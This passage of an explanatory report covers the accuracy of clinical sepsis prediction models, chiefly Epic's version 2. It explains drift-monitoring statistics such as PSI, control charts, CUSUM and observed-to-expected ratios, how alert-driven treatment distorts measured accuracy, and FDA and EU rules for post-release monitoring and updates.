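Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025 at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then calculated the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis.

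| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

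MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but sepsis was so rare there that false alarms outnumbered true ones by about four to one. Among 10,000 visits, about 180 involved sepsis, and the model caught 108 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 9,820 visits, or about 390.

The thresholds differed even more. According to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommends a score of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more at Emory.

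Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan, which treats more complex patients. The model needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all Michigan cases, although an alarm could have done little for patients who were septic within an hour of arriving.

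A single hospital can change over the years in the same ways that these four differ from one another. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that takes over rural practices. The 2026 validation does not show whether accuracy lasted, because it gives one overall figure for each health system, based on the first two to 17 months of use.

The measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, without showing the scores to staff. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second would see its measured accuracy drop sharply even if the model and patients stayed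 the same.

### Checking the inputs

Drift monitoring means repeated checks on a model in use. The quickest checks compare recent inputs with those from a reference period, because they don't require waiting for outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If p is the share of patients in a category during the reference period and q is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

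The sum runs over all the categories. Suppose that half of the patients used to have a fever and 70% do now:

(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert when the index exceeds 0.25. This change would not trigger an alert; the share of patients with a fever would have to reach about 74%. The index is even less sensitive to changes in rare inputs. If the share of patients with a particular diagnosis triples from 1% to 3%, the index is only 0.02.

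Small samples cause the opposite problem. When nothing has changed, the index still averages about (number of categories − 1) / (number of patients), assuming a large reference sample. With ten categories and 40 patients, that average is 0.225, so the index would often exceed 0.25 by chance alone.

The index also cannot show whether a change matters, because more fevers would raise it equally whether or not fever was still a good sign of bacterial sepsis. A check for missing values is cruder but sometimes more useful. When the Boston hospital changed its record software, one heart-rate input became empty for every new patient, which this check would have revealed immediately.

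### Checking the outputs

Hospitals can also use a control chart to track how often the model raises an alert. The chart has a centre line at the usual rate and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to investigate.

The figures from the 24 hospitals are enough for a rough test. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.0% of patients had an alert each day, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points between weeks. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is therefore 10.3%. The number of alerts averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, so its upper limit is 1,047.

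| Week | Share with an alert (limit 10.3%) | Alerts per day (limit 1,047) |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the first case | 9.4% | 921 |
| 1 week after | 10.6%, signal | 911 |
| 2 weeks after | 15.2%, signal | 1,042 |
| 3 weeks after | 20.5%, signal | 1,363, signal |

A chart of the share of patients with alerts would have signaled a change two weeks before a chart of the number of alerts, which would have done so only at about the time Michigan paused its alerts. But the early signal came from a fall in the number of patients, since the number of alerts had not yet risen. Staff would still have to find out what had changed. A single hospital would also have noisier figures and wider limits than the 24 hospitals combined.

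Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a stable measure follows a normal distribution, one point in 370 falls outside the three-standard-deviation limits by chance. Version 2 of the sepsis model has 66 inputs, so checking each one weekly would mean 3,432 checks and about nine false alarms a year.

Control charts are slow to detect small, lasting changes. Suppose the alert rate rises by one standard deviation and stays there. Each week has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so detection takes 44 weeks on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead:

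S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5)

Here z_t is this week's distance from the usual rate, in standard deviations, and a typical rule signals when S exceeds 5. In the example, S grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches 5 after about ten weeks. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists several research teams that have applied CUSUM charts to medical AI.

### Checking accuracy

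Only a comparison with actual outcomes can show directly that predictions have become wrong. The simplest comparison is the observed-to-expected ratio, which needs enough events to separate a real change from chance. If a model predicts E events, the observed number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √E, so a 30% excess is 0.3E / √E, or 0.3√E, standard deviations above the expected number.

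| Expected events | Observed, with a 30% excess | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations | Chance of crossing a limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.5 | 5 | 1.5 | about 10% |
| 100 | 130 | 10 | 3 | about 50% |
| 225 | 292.5 | 15 | 4.5 | about 90% |

With 25 expected events, the check would miss a 30% excess nine times out of ten. With 100, it would still miss half, because the observed number is as likely to fall below the limit of 130 as above it. A 10% excess needs 900 expected events to reach three standard deviations. With 25 expected events, a limit of two standard deviations would catch a 30% excess about a third of the time, but false alarms from too many events would rise from one in 740 checks to one in 44.

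Collecting enough events can take weeks or years. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months of the 2026 study, so it would reach 225 cases in about three weeks. The Dutch heart centre that tested EuroSCORE II had about 55 deaths among 2,300 patients, so it would need about 4,200 patients to expect 100 deaths.

Outcomes can also take a long time to observe. If a model predicts death within 30 days, its predictions for January's patients cannot be fully checked until early March. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes also measuring how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as death within five days, as a warning sign. This helps only if the same changes affect both outcomes.

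### When the alarm changes the outcome

Treatment prompted by an alarm can greatly distort the model's measured accuracy. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 and 20 of the other 900 would develop sepsis. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the 40 cases.

| Measure | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40% | 20% |
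| Sepsis cases that the model flagged | 67% | 50% |
| Unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, if 60 cases were expected | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The model is equally good in both columns. If a hospital recalibrated it to the treated patients, the predicted risks would fall by a third. Fewer patients would then reach the threshold, and some cases that doctors now prevent would occur.

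Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this bias in simulations. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed positive predictive value was about 65% away from its true value and the observed sensitivity (the share of cases flagged) about 40% away. The researchers propose estimating how much the alarm changed the event rate and removing that effect:

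true positive predictive value = observed value − (change in event rate / share of patients flagged)

In the example, treatment cut the event rate from 6% to 4%, a change of −2 percentage points, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The correction gives 20% − (−2% / 10%) = 40%, the correct value. The formula also recovered the true values in the simulations. To use the formula, a hospital would have to know how well the treatment works and why some patients receive it and others do not, and the hospital cannot fully verify either from its own records. It could instead withhold alerts from a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

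The alarm can also make the sepsis model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 criteria require a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that leads a doctor to order both can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no noticeable change in sepsis rates at the four health systems after version 2 arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Both facts make a large effect less likely, but rates could also have stayed stable because extra recorded cases offset prevented ones.

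### Four systems after release

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large health organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. In the table, "slope" is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1.

| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
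|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patients getting worse | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

After six months, the sepsis system's AUROC had barely changed but its slope had clearly fallen, so someone monitoring only the AUROC would have noticed the problem much later. In the scan-based system, by contrast, discrimination declined substantially. The speed of outcome-based checks also depended on the task, since confirmed outcomes took three to 14 days for sepsis and two to eight weeks for diagnosis.

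Warning signs in the data were available immediately. Missing inputs and data delays increased before or alongside the loss of calibration, and both were more closely related to it than changes in patients' age and sex were. Kopanitsa concludes that hospitals should watch these signs first and use outcomes to confirm a problem. But each system supplied at most 24 monthly figures, and measures that drift steadily over the same months can be correlated without one causing the other. Kopanitsa also set no alarm limits for the warning signs, so the false alarms they would have raised cannot be counted from this study.

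Treatment could explain part of the decline. Predicted risks became too high in all four systems, and calibration intercepts moved furthest from zero in A and B (−0.36 and −0.41, compared with −0.17 and −0.19 in C and D). Staff responded to A and B with escalation lists or alerts, while C raised no alerts that interrupt doctors. If early treatment prevented events among patients with the highest scores, the risks would appear too high and the slope would fall, as in the example above. Four systems are too few to test this, and A and B also had the largest problems with missing data. Kopanitsa acknowledges that treatment can distort the outcomes but does not estimate by how much.

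Other evidence of monitoring in practice is limited. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time as false positives increased. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

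### Rules for makers after release

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and it has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An alarm inside a hospital's record system could be either regulated or exempt.

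Makers of regulated devices must report harmful events and maintain a quality system. Event reports are poorly suited to detecting drift, because a missed sepsis case looks the same whether the model is ageing or was never able to catch it. US politicians and regulators are still debating how to monitor accuracy in use. Congress told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this, and the agency asked for public comments on methods in September 2025. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers their whole life, including monitoring after release, and was still not final in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

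The rules for updating a model are clearer. Normally, a maker that changes a device significantly needs a new application. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned changes
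- the method for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

For example, a maker could plan to recalibrate a sepsis model every year on recent patients and specify the test that each new version must pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those updates without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan can still require a new application. The guidance is not binding, and a plan is optional.

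In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life and to report serious incidents. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems. It lets makers change a system without a new assessment if they specified the changes in the original one. These parts of the act did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that neither US nor European authorities specify a method for detecting a fall in performance.

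Hospitals therefore have to make many of these choices themselves. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that works on safe health care, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. It is looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals buying such devices to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who has the authority to switch a device off.
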